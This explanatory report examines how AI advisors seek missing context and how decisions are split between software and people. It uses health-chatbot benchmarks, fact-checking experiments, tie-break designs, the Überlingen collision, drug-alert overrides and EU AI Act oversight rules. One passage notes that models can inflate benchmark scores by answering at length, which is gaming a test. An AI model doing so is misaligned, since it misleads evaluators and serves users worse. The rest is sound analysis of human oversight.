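A more recent test, *PSEBench* (2026), uses reports of patient safety incidents, some of which lack information needed to classify the incident. GPT-5.5 scored 82.2 out of 100 for detecting that something was missing and 77.3 for identifying what it was. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored 36.5 for detection.

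The best-known health test for AI models, OpenAI's HealthBench, has a context-seeking section, which according to *Medmarks* (2026) covers whether a model recognizes when key information is missing and seeks the most informative context. Doctors write scoring criteria for each conversation, and an AI judge applies them. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, scored 35.2 percent on 495 context-seeking cases. But that score covers accuracy and completeness, so it does not measure how well they ask for missing information.

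Most newer published scores are for the whole test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 63.4 percent for that model on HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test, and 60.9 percent for Claude Fable 5. These scores are adjusted for length because long answers tend to earn more points. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, which deducts about 3 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000. Without the adjustment, Claude Opus 5 scores 67.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 62.4. With it, Opus scores 57.8 and Sol scores 59.1. A model may be able to earn points by covering every possibility at length when a single question would have served the user better.

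Comparisons between AI models and human experts have had mixed results. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors failed to seek necessary context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did, but the doctors were writing replies to set conversations, not interviewing patients. In the simulated psychiatric interviews of *MentalHospital* (2026), human experts gathered information more efficiently than the best of 12 models.

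Some tests don't let the model ask for missing facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test forced the service to choose one of four letters and suppressed clarifying questions. If they are right, the result applies to advice based on a fixed description, and the service might do better or worse in a real conversation.

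### Which question is worth asking

An advisor should ask a question when the expected gain from the answer is greater than the cost of asking. The gain comes only from answers that would change the recommendation. If just one answer would change it, the rule is to ask when

p × G > c,

where p is the chance of getting that answer, G is the benefit of changing the recommendation if the user gives it, and c is the cost of asking.

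Suppose 2 percent of people who tell a chatbot they are vomiting take insulin. For them, going to hospital is better than staying home by the equivalent of 100 hours of their time on average, including those who would recover anyway. For everyone else, going to hospital wastes 4 hours.

If the chatbot can't ask questions, advising everyone to stay at home loses an average of 0.02 × 100 = 2 hours, while sending everyone to hospital loses 0.98 × 4 = 3.9 hours, so it should recommend staying at home. If it can ask whether the person takes insulin, only a "yes" changes the recommendation, and that change saves 100 hours. Asking therefore saves 2 hours on average, and the question takes a few seconds to answer.

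The chatbot should ask even though its first recommendation is right for 98 percent of people. A model that asks only when its confidence is low would probably skip this question, because it has good reason to be confident. Asking what the person ate might make the cause much clearer, but it doesn't help here if the answer wouldn't change the advice.

Plain wording matters because the question is worth less if people answer it badly. Hua's patient, for example, calls the diabetes a "sugar problem" and the insulin a "shot". If a quarter of insulin users didn't recognise themselves in the question, its value would fall to 1.5 hours.

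OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as following much the same rule, asking "when the answer could change the outcome" and filling in routine gaps itself. But any advisor can apply the rule only to questions it thinks of. Doctors have standard lists of questions, and insulin is an obvious thing to ask about, but no list for bakeries includes burst pipes. An open question, such as whether anything unusual is happening, can reveal a broken-leg cue that nobody anticipated, but the user then has to recognise which facts are relevant.

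### Training models to ask

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to training, which teaches models to answer even when important context is missing. Developers can change this by rewarding useful questions, but rewarding every question would produce a model that never stops asking. A better reward gives credit for a correct final answer and deducts a little for each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each question loses 0.02, asking improves the expected score only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. The reward also has to reflect how serious each mistake is, or the model will learn to ignore rare emergencies.

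To test whether such training works, researchers have to separate the effect of better questions from that of better medical reasoning. *ALFA* (2025), which trains models to ask better clinical questions, does this by running MediQ with two models. One decides when to ask and gives the diagnosis, and stays the same throughout. Only the model that writes the questions changes, so any gain in accuracy comes from the questions.

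Sayres and colleagues made a chatbot by training a model through rewards (reinforcement learning) and changing its instructions. They had 130 people use both this chatbot and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for their own health questions. The trained chatbot asked a question in its first reply in 96 percent of conversations, compared with 10 percent for the standard one. People rated the trained chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their situation.

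The study measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was right. The trained chatbot also had a different screen, with its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, which may explain some of the preference.

The same study gives some support to the objection that many questions can be a burden. People had no clear preference about which chatbot they would choose next time. Interviewees who preferred the standard chatbot generally wanted a comprehensive answer and felt less need to narrow the topic. Conversations with the trained chatbot were longer when people asked about the cause of symptoms, but not when they asked about other subjects. The participants had volunteered to spend time with a chatbot, so ordinary users may have less patience.

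The most valuable question should therefore come first. If a chatbot put the insulin question at the end of a long list, and a fifth of users gave up and stayed at home before reaching it, the question's value would fall from 2 hours to 1.6. Showing a provisional answer beside the questions reduces the burden but could also encourage people to leave before they mention the diabetes.

### Records, sensors and live data

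An advisor with access to the patient's records could learn about the insulin without asking. Such access helps most when users don't know a fact or don't realize it matters. For example, a navigation app can detect from other drivers' phones that nobody is crossing a bridge, which a driver approaching it for the first time wouldn't know.

But a prescription record would not show that the patient skipped an injection last night. A glucose sensor might show that something was wrong, but not that the patient planned to sleep it off. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases just by reading the referral letter and talking to the patient, before any examination or tests. Tests have improved since then, but doctors can still learn some facts only from the patient.

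More data can also make an advisor's answers worse. Li and colleagues found that their models did better when irrelevant information was filtered out, so answering one good question may be more useful than handing over a complete medical history. Missing entries are ambiguous too, since a record that lists no allergies may mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked.

Giving the advisor access to records exposes more private information than asking a question does. A question about insulin reveals one fact, and the user can refuse to answer. A full medical record may also reveal psychiatric treatment or a past pregnancy unrelated to the vomiting. A records system could limit this by showing the advisor only whether the patient has had an insulin prescription in the past year.

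Collecting live data may intrude on other people's privacy. To pick up the remark about the burst pipe, the bakery software would have needed a microphone in the shop that recorded every customer's conversation. It could have asked the manager on Thursday evening instead.

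## Dividing decisions between the advisor and the person

The manager of one bakery can answer a question every Thursday evening, but a chain with 400 bakeries makes 400 such decisions a day, so its head office has to decide in advance which ones people will review. Usually, a person sees the advice and decides every case. The chain could instead let the software decide whenever its confidence is high. It could also have the manager and the software forecast separately and call in a second person when the forecasts conflict, or let the software choose within limits the manager sets.

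### Automating the confident cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used fact-checking to work out which cases an AI should decide alone. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates against the right answers, so that about 80 percent of the statements with an estimate of 80 percent were true. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access, but participants had a link to a Google search and could find facts that the AI lacked.

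People were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI on statements where its estimate was 50 percent, getting 62 percent right while the AI's answer was no better than chance. But when its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to copy it.

This suggests a rule for dividing the work. If the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at x, its best answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of statements people get right after seeing that estimate. The AI should decide alone when

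max(x, 1 − x) > V(x),

and a person should decide otherwise.

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it, so there would be no reason to automate any decisions. Automation helped here mainly because people were overconfident. For example, 29 percent of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI's estimates.

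In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tried the rule on 2,000 other people.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see every estimate and decide | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
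| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The first-stage data had predicted 75.1 percent for the last arrangement, so the rule worked about as well as expected. Showing people the estimates for the uncertain statements made no clear difference.

People may have less to add now. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the newer model, the best policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

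### When the confident system lacks a fact

An AI can be confident even when it lacks a local fact, so this rule may not send the case to a person. Suppose the chain's software is confident about 80 percent of its forecasts, and news like the burst pipe is just as common when the software is confident as when it isn't. Then 80 percent of such news concerns forecasts that no manager will review.

The rule allows for local information if people had their usual information when the researchers measured V(x), but V(x) is an average. Suppose the software is confident in 1,000 cases and right in 950, and in 20 of the other 50 the manager knows why it is wrong. If managers review all 1,000, correct those 20 and make 60 correct forecasts wrong, 90 forecasts end up wrong, compared with 50 for the software alone. The rule therefore favours automation, even though it leaves 20 errors that a manager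 could have corrected.

Those 20 errors may be much more serious than the others. If each is as bad as ten ordinary errors, automation does as much harm as 230 ordinary errors, and review as much as 90. The chain could also leave the software in charge but let managers stop an order when they have a definite fact to enter. If managers correct 15 of the 20 serious errors this way and spoil 5 good forecasts, the total falls to 40 errors, which do as much harm as 85 ordinary ones.

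This works only if the fact reaches someone who can act on it. A customer may tell the manager about the burst pipe whether or not the manager is looking at a forecast. But a radiologist who never opens a case will not see the note about the patient's cough.

People who do see a confident estimate may look less hard for such facts. In the fact-checking experiment, they spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50 percent estimate. Seeing the estimate made people's own evidence only about three percentage points less accurate on statements that the AI rated as probably false, and made almost no difference on the rest. But anyone could look up the facts in that experiment, whereas someone who stops asking about the office block may never hear about the pipe.

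A hospital could not simply adopt the cut-offs of 33 and 69 percent. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption is usually false when the person and the AI use the same evidence, as the radiologists and their AI did.

### Separate judgements and a tie-break

*Beyond AI advice* examines an arrangement in which the people judging a case never see the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and makes the final decision.

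Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. When people receive advice that contradicts their own answer, let h be the share of correct advice they accept and f the share of wrong advice they accept. If everyone makes mistakes independently, the accuracy of the two arrangements is

advice: pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah

tie-break: pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, and people accept 60 percent of its correct advice and 30 percent of its wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the results are as follows.

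| First person and AI | Cases | Right with advice | Right with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the person right | 140 | 98 | 98 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 144 | 168 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 802 | 826 |

Accuracy is 80.2 percent when the AI advises the person and 82.6 percent when a second person breaks ties. The whole difference comes from the 240 cases in which only the AI is right. A second person who is new to the case gets 70 percent of these right, while people who have already made up their minds accept only 60 percent of the corrections. The tie-break requires the second person to judge 380 of the 1,000 cases.

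The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as recognising skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. They simulated the tie-break by pairing judgements that people had made without AI. The tie-break was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI also explained its advice, the tie-break did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people recognised only 51 percent of the time, so the second person was hardly better than chance.

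The real participants were more stubborn than those in the worked example. When the AI was right and contradicted them, they accepted its advice only 34 percent of the time, while a second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its advice rejected it 80 percent of the time, while a second person rejected it only 47 percent. The tie-break did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases.

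*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the tie-break with a human majority vote, in which a third person judges only if the first two disagree. With the figures above, the vote would be right 78.4 percent of the time and use an average of 2.42 people per case, compared with 1.38 for the tie-break. In six real datasets, the tie-break was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the vote and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements.

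But in all six, the machine alone was more accurate than the tie-break. In the worked example, the tie-break beats the AI's 80 percent only because the example assumes independent mistakes. In the real data, people and machines tended to make mistakes on the same cases, and people usually agreed with each other even more than with the machines. If the second person always agreed with the first, the tie-break would always give the first person's answer and be right only 70 percent of the time.

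### A second person without the first person's information

Everyone in these datasets judged the same images, videos or descriptions. But at work, one person may be right because they know something another doesn't.

Suppose that in the 140 cases where only the first person is right, the reason is a remark the patient made in the consulting room. A second doctor who has only the file that the AI used will tend to reach the AI's conclusion, and may be right in just 20 percent of these cases. The tie-break then gets 28 of them right instead of 98, and its overall accuracy falls to 75.6 percent, which is worse than both advice and letting the AI decide everything. To match advice, the tie-break needs the second doctor to be right in at least 53 percent of the 140 cases.

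The first doctor can remedy this by writing down the remark. If the second doctor then gets 90 percent of these cases right, overall accuracy rises to 85.4 percent. The first doctor should pass on the remark but not the diagnosis, because a second doctor who knows the diagnosis may defer to it even when it is wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* suggests using the best performers as tie-breakers. With a strong tie-breaker, the weakest third of participants did 17 points better than they had with AI advice. Choosing tie-breakers this way makes sense when the disagreement is about how to read an image. But a senior doctor who reads X-rays better than a junior colleague may still know less about a patient the junior has just examined.

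A missing fact can also go unnoticed when the person and the advisor agree. If an assistant hears about the burst pipe and forgets to tell the manager, the manager and the software may both forecast an ordinary Friday, and no second person will look at the order.

### A better AI and worse decisions

People may have local information, know its value and still have a reason to ignore it. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models someone who would rather be wrong with an AI than wrong alone.

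Their numerical example can be read as a doctor checking for a condition that 40 percent of patients have. The doctor's own evidence is right 80 percent of the time, and the AI is right just under 75 percent of the time. The doctor scores 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a mistake the AI also made, and −3 for a mistake made by overruling the AI. The doctor then scores best by diagnosing the condition only when both the AI and the doctor's own evidence point to it, which gives the right answer 81 percent of the time.

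Now suppose the AI's accuracy reaches exactly 75 percent. It reports the condition in a patient, but the doctor's evidence points the other way. The chance that the patient has the condition is one in three, so the AI is probably wrong. The doctor's average scores are

overruling the AI: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3

following the AI: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3.

If the AI improves any further, the doctor scores higher by following it, even though it is still probably wrong about this patient. The doctor then always follows it, and the accuracy of the decisions drops from 81 to 75 percent. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this point the dependency threshold. The AI would have to become 81 percent accurate to make up for the information the doctor has stopped using.

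The drop disappears if a mistaken override is no worse for the doctor than a mistake shared with the AI. The doctor would then keep using both sources until the AI was about 86 percent accurate, at which point relying on it alone would lose nothing. In the opposite case, called the humility threshold, the doctor gains so much from being right when the AI is wrong that a slight improvement in the doctor's own skill leads them to ignore good advice.

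The paper is theoretical, but it cites research that found a significant psychological burden on tennis umpires when AI overruled them. An employer who installs a better AI could look for the effect by checking whether staff still override it when they have definite facts. If overrides almost stop after the upgrade, the staff may be protecting themselves.

### Limits on what the system may choose

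*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) studies caps and floors that people set on an algorithm's choices. In its example, pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon to a petrol station manager. The station around the corner charges $4.80, and the manager refuses to go above $5.00, so the price becomes $5.00. If the software had recommended $4.95, the manager would have accepted it. Dietvorst's experiments instead limited how far people could change a model's figure.

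A cap above the best price can only help, because it removes only prices that are too high. A cap below the best price also pulls down good recommendations. A fixed cap based on a manager's general experience becomes less useful as the software gathers data, because the software's errors shrink while the cap stays as rough as before. Suppose the bakery software estimates average Friday sales from past Fridays, when sales varied with a standard deviation of 20 loaves. With 50 Fridays of data, in the model, a cap is guaranteed to help if, when it is too low, the gap is typically no more than 2 loaves. With 200 Fridays, that margin shrinks to one loaf.

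More data does not help if the software is missing something important. According to Chen and colleagues, a limit set by a person can still improve the result when the software doesn't account for a competitor, makes a wrong assumption about how demand responds to price, or has errors in its records.

Suppose a petrol station sells 12 − 2p + q thousand gallons, where p is its own price in dollars and q is the competitor's. If the two stations have always changed their prices together, sales in the records will fall by only 1,000 gallons for each dollar increase, but a station that raises its price alone loses 2,000. Software with no data on the competitor's price will settle on $6, and more records of the same kind will only increase its confidence in that price. If the competitor now charges $4, the station takes $24,000 at $6 but $32,000 by matching the competitor. A manager who can see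 the competitor's sign nearby can make this change without knowing the formula.

Setting a limit for the advisor works well when a person knows something that rules out some choices but doesn't settle which of the others is best. For example, a lorry driver can enter the vehicle's height and let the app choose the route. The bakery manager could cap Friday's order at 80 loaves, which would still allow a smaller order if the software later lowered its forecast to 70 because of snow. But the manager has to remove the cap when the offices reopen, or the following Friday's order will be too small.

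### Choosing an arrangement

The best arrangement depends on who has the useful facts and how accurate each side is. Amin and colleagues likewise find that whether to combine people with the AI or automate the decision depends partly on how much their information overlaps. None of these studies compared all the arrangements on the same cases, so the choices below are based partly on the arithmetic above.

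| Who has the useful facts | Suitable arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has everything people have and reasons better | The AI decides | Checking facts that the AI can look up |
| People know more mainly where the AI is unsure | The AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest | Stocking car parts, where buyers know most about new ones |
| A rare, decisive fact could affect any case | The AI decides unless someone enters such a fact | The burst pipe |
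| Several people have the same facts but make different mistakes | Separate judgements and a tie-break | Photographs of skin lesions |
| One person has important facts in most cases | That person sees the advice and decides | Sending out critical care crews |
| Someone knows that certain choices are impossible or unwise | The AI chooses within limits | A tall lorry and a low bridge |

An organisation may need more than one of these arrangements. The bakery chain could let its software place ordinary orders, allow managers to stop an order when they have information the software lacks, and cap every order at what the ovens can bake. If a manager stops an order because of the burst pipe, head office should not let a colleague who doesn't know about the pipe decide between the manager and the software.

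Finding the best combination by trial and error is difficult. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) models a machine that learns how to advise someone with private information. The machine observes the outcome of each decision, but it cannot work out what the person would have done with different advice, because it doesn't have the person's information. In the worst case, it has to try its possible rules for giving advice one at a time. A company will therefore probably learn more from a proper trial of three or four arrangements than from constant small changes to hundreds of settings.

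## Rules that require people to follow, check or depart from advice

A bakery chain that shows managers the software's recommendation must also tell them what they may do with it. It could require them to bake the recommended number except in listed circumstances, let them change it freely, or let them change it if they write down why. It could also require them to stop the order whenever a specified event occurs. The best rule depends on who is likely to have the facts the software lacks.

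| Rule | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice unless a named exception applies | The advisor usually has facts the judge lacks, and the exceptions are few and predictable | Collision warnings in aircraft |
| Override freely | The judge often has important facts, of kinds nobody could list beforehand | Sending out critical care crews |
| Override with a recorded reason | The judge sometimes has such facts but also overrides out of habit | Drug alerts in hospitals |
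| Stop or depart when a named condition occurs | Anyone on the spot can notice a particular fact that the advisor lacks | A barrier across a recommended road |

The wrong rule can lose a business money. A manager required to follow the software would have baked 120 loaves on the day of the burst pipe, because nobody would have thought to list a burst pipe as an exception. The car parts retailer let its buyers override the software freely and lost money on older products, where the buyers had little to add.

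### The Überlingen collision

Pilots have a strict rule about following one automated advisor, partly because of an accident on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

The Tupolev's crew had two advisors, an air traffic controller in Zurich and TCAS. TCAS is an on-board system that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if one comes dangerously close. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

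Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from cockpit recordings and flight data in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
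| 33 | A Tupolev copilot points out that TCAS "says" climb, and the captain replies, "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports to Zurich that it is descending because of TCAS |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both descending |

The controller's first message took almost eight seconds. By the time TCAS instructed the crew to climb, the captain had asked for a descent and the pilot was pushing the control column forward. A copilot with no official role on the flight twice pointed out the contradiction.

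The controller was working alone, which his employer had tolerated on quiet nights for years. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) adds that his conflict warning system and main telephone line were out of service. Until about two minutes before the accident, he had been trying to reach another airport on a reserve line. He gave his first instruction at least 45 seconds too late.

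The controller also didn't know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend. His instruction could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, since the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original height when they collided. The two TCAS systems had coordinated their instructions, so the advisor on board had information the controller lacked. TCAS also gets new positions much more often than a controller does from even the best radar, according to SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023).

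The Tupolev's crew had some evidence that the controller was mistaken, because he told them the other aircraft was ahead to their right and they could see it on the left. But they had only seconds to work out what the mistake meant, and their rules did not make clear which advisor to follow. The BFU found the regulations and manuals incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first.

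### Follow the system, with one exception

According to MiGFlug, the investigation concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The BFU asked for a clear rule, as did Japan after investigating a 2001 near-collision between two of its own airliners. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, gave TCAS instructions priority over the controller's.

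SKYbrary's *ACAS* describes the current international procedure for airborne collision avoidance systems. When the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, pilots must respond immediately, even if the controller has told them to do something else. They may depart from the advisory only if following it "would jeopardise the safety of the airplane". UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same requirement and exception in British law.

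The exception is narrow. An aircraft near its maximum altitude may be unable to climb as instructed, but European guidance reported by FlightGlobal is to climb at least a little and not to descend. Seeing the other aircraft does not justify disregarding an advisory either. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, warned that some crews might read their manuals as allowing them to do so because of what they could see. A pilot can see another aircraft's lights but be unable to judge its height or what its crew is about to do.

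*ACAS Bulletin 22*, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, states that pilots must comply with the controller until TCAS issues a resolution advisory. Controllers plan several minutes ahead for all the traffic in the area, so a pilot who turns away after only a traffic warning may upset a plan that was already working. Once a resolution advisory appears, the immediate danger matters more than the wider plan.

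A crew can't safely stop to check which advisor is right. The Tupolev had 36 seconds from the instruction to climb until the collision, and the controller's first message had lasted nearly eight seconds. The BFU rejected consulting the controller first because there might be too little time left to avoid the other aircraft. The crew should act before telling the controller.

Obeying the system's instruction also helps the other crew, whose instruction was chosen to fit with it. EUROCONTROL (2007) describes a case in which the controller gave an Airbus and a Boeing instructions that contradicted their systems. Both crews followed their systems, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

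### Drug alerts and recorded reasons

Doctors override alerts far more often than pilots could safely override the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Many hospitals have software that warns doctors when a drug they prescribe may interact badly with another or trigger an allergy. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, reports that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87 percent.

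A high override rate doesn't show that the doctors were wrong. The same review describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. A doctor who overrode 42 of the 48, or about 87 percent, could have heeded all four or none. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 percent fewer alerts. This was a failed system, so the usual share of insignificant alerts may be lower.

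*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that alert fatigue can make overriding a habit. A rule that requires doctors to give a reason for overriding is meant to interrupt this habit, but their reasons aren't always informative.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, choosing a reason from a list each time. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These plans may be sensible after one high reading, but they don't explain why the advice was wrong, and someone would have to check whether the doctors carried them out.

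In 98 free-text comments, some doctors wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, which is local information if the software didn't have it. Others left the decision to another doctor or complained that the alert disrupted their work. Neither response is evidence about which drug is right, though the complaint is a reason to redesign the alert.

Override records can also reveal a fact that the alert should take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down a group of common painkillers. Doctors overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, but only about 4 percent of the rest. These figures cannot show that the overrides were right, because a patient who has taken a painkiller before may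 not have tolerated it well. If previous use without harm turns out to be a good reason to override, the software could check patients' records for it.

Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant to remind hospital doctors to check a newly admitted patient's medicines, but also appeared by accident when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Asking every outpatient doctor for a reason for overriding it would waste time, though the first few answers would help someone find the fault.

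None of these studies compared the same alert with and without a required reason, so they don't show that requiring one improves prescribing. There is better evidence that people respond to how strict an alert is. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts at a specialist hospital stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, compared with 54.2 percent for warnings and 1 percent for reminders. But the hospital used different alert levels for different kinds of problem, and the figures include any stopped prescriptions that were right for the patient.

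Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert is most likely to be useful if alerts are rare and the reason has to name a fact. If writing a reason took 20 seconds, answering 48 alerts would take 16 minutes per admission, nearly all of it spent on alerts that didn't matter. Answering 12 would take four minutes. A pharmacist could then review the reasons and correct either the patient's record or the alert.

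### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override them. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. The bakery software would not normally count as high-risk.

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

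- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware that people may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

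Article 14 therefore guarantees the power to override but doesn't specify when to use it. It also mentions only the danger of relying on AI too much, not the danger of relying on it too little. Disclosing the AI's inputs would fit the requirement on limitations, though the article doesn't expressly require this disclosure.

The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

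The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 10 percent of them. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, about 10 false matches get through. If the second checker simply agrees with the first, 100 do. When both look at the same pair of photographs, the number will probably be somewhere between 10 and 100, and neither will discover that the person was abroad that day unless someone checks.

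Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

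One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

### Green's objection to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are often unable to perform the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at judging how accurate an algorithm is.

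Green's second objection is that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the blame falls on a front-line employee who had little control over the software, while the agency and its supplier escape responsibility.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it. If an algorithm leaves out criteria that matter, Green would have the agency fix it rather than expect staff to compensate.

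That advice is good for a criterion that developers can add, such as an existing field in a patient's record, but less useful for a remark someone overhears. The experiments and workplace records support Green's view that a general power to override often does harm, but they also include child-welfare staff who noticed faulty scores and merchants who improved an algorithm's forecasts. People can supply a missing fact even if they are poor judges of the algorithm as a whole.

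*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that effective oversight requires a person with enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overworked doctor who dismisses every alert has the power to prevent harm but may have lost some self-control. The Tupolev's captain could make the aircraft climb or descend but didn't know what the Boeing's crew had been told.

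Leiden University (2026) summarises a similar analysis of Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who looks at the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink also cautions against assuming that adding a person automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

Meeting such conditions on paper may not be enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses ways to assess oversight, from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether people press it at the right time takes a test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that effective oversight has to reduce both the risks from the AI and the risks people introduce by intervening. A hospital could test this in a simulation by mixing correct recommendations with ones that contain realistic errors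 or leave out facts, and counting how many good recommendations staff reject for each bad one they catch.

These replies partly concede Green's point, since they also require an organisation to prove that human oversight works. But they allow a larger role than Green does for overseers who have specific knowledge and clear instructions for using it.

### When a rule should require departure

An organisation can give such an instruction by naming a condition that obliges the judge to depart from the advice. This takes away discretion, as the rule for pilots does, so the condition should meet four requirements. The judge must be able to observe it, and the organisation must know that the advisor doesn't use it. False alarms must be rare enough, given the harm at stake, for departing to be worthwhile under the odds-and-cost rule. The judge must also have something safe to do instead.

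| Test | Barrier across a recommended road | Allergy missing from the patient's record | Manager's feeling that Friday will be slow |
|---|---|---|---|
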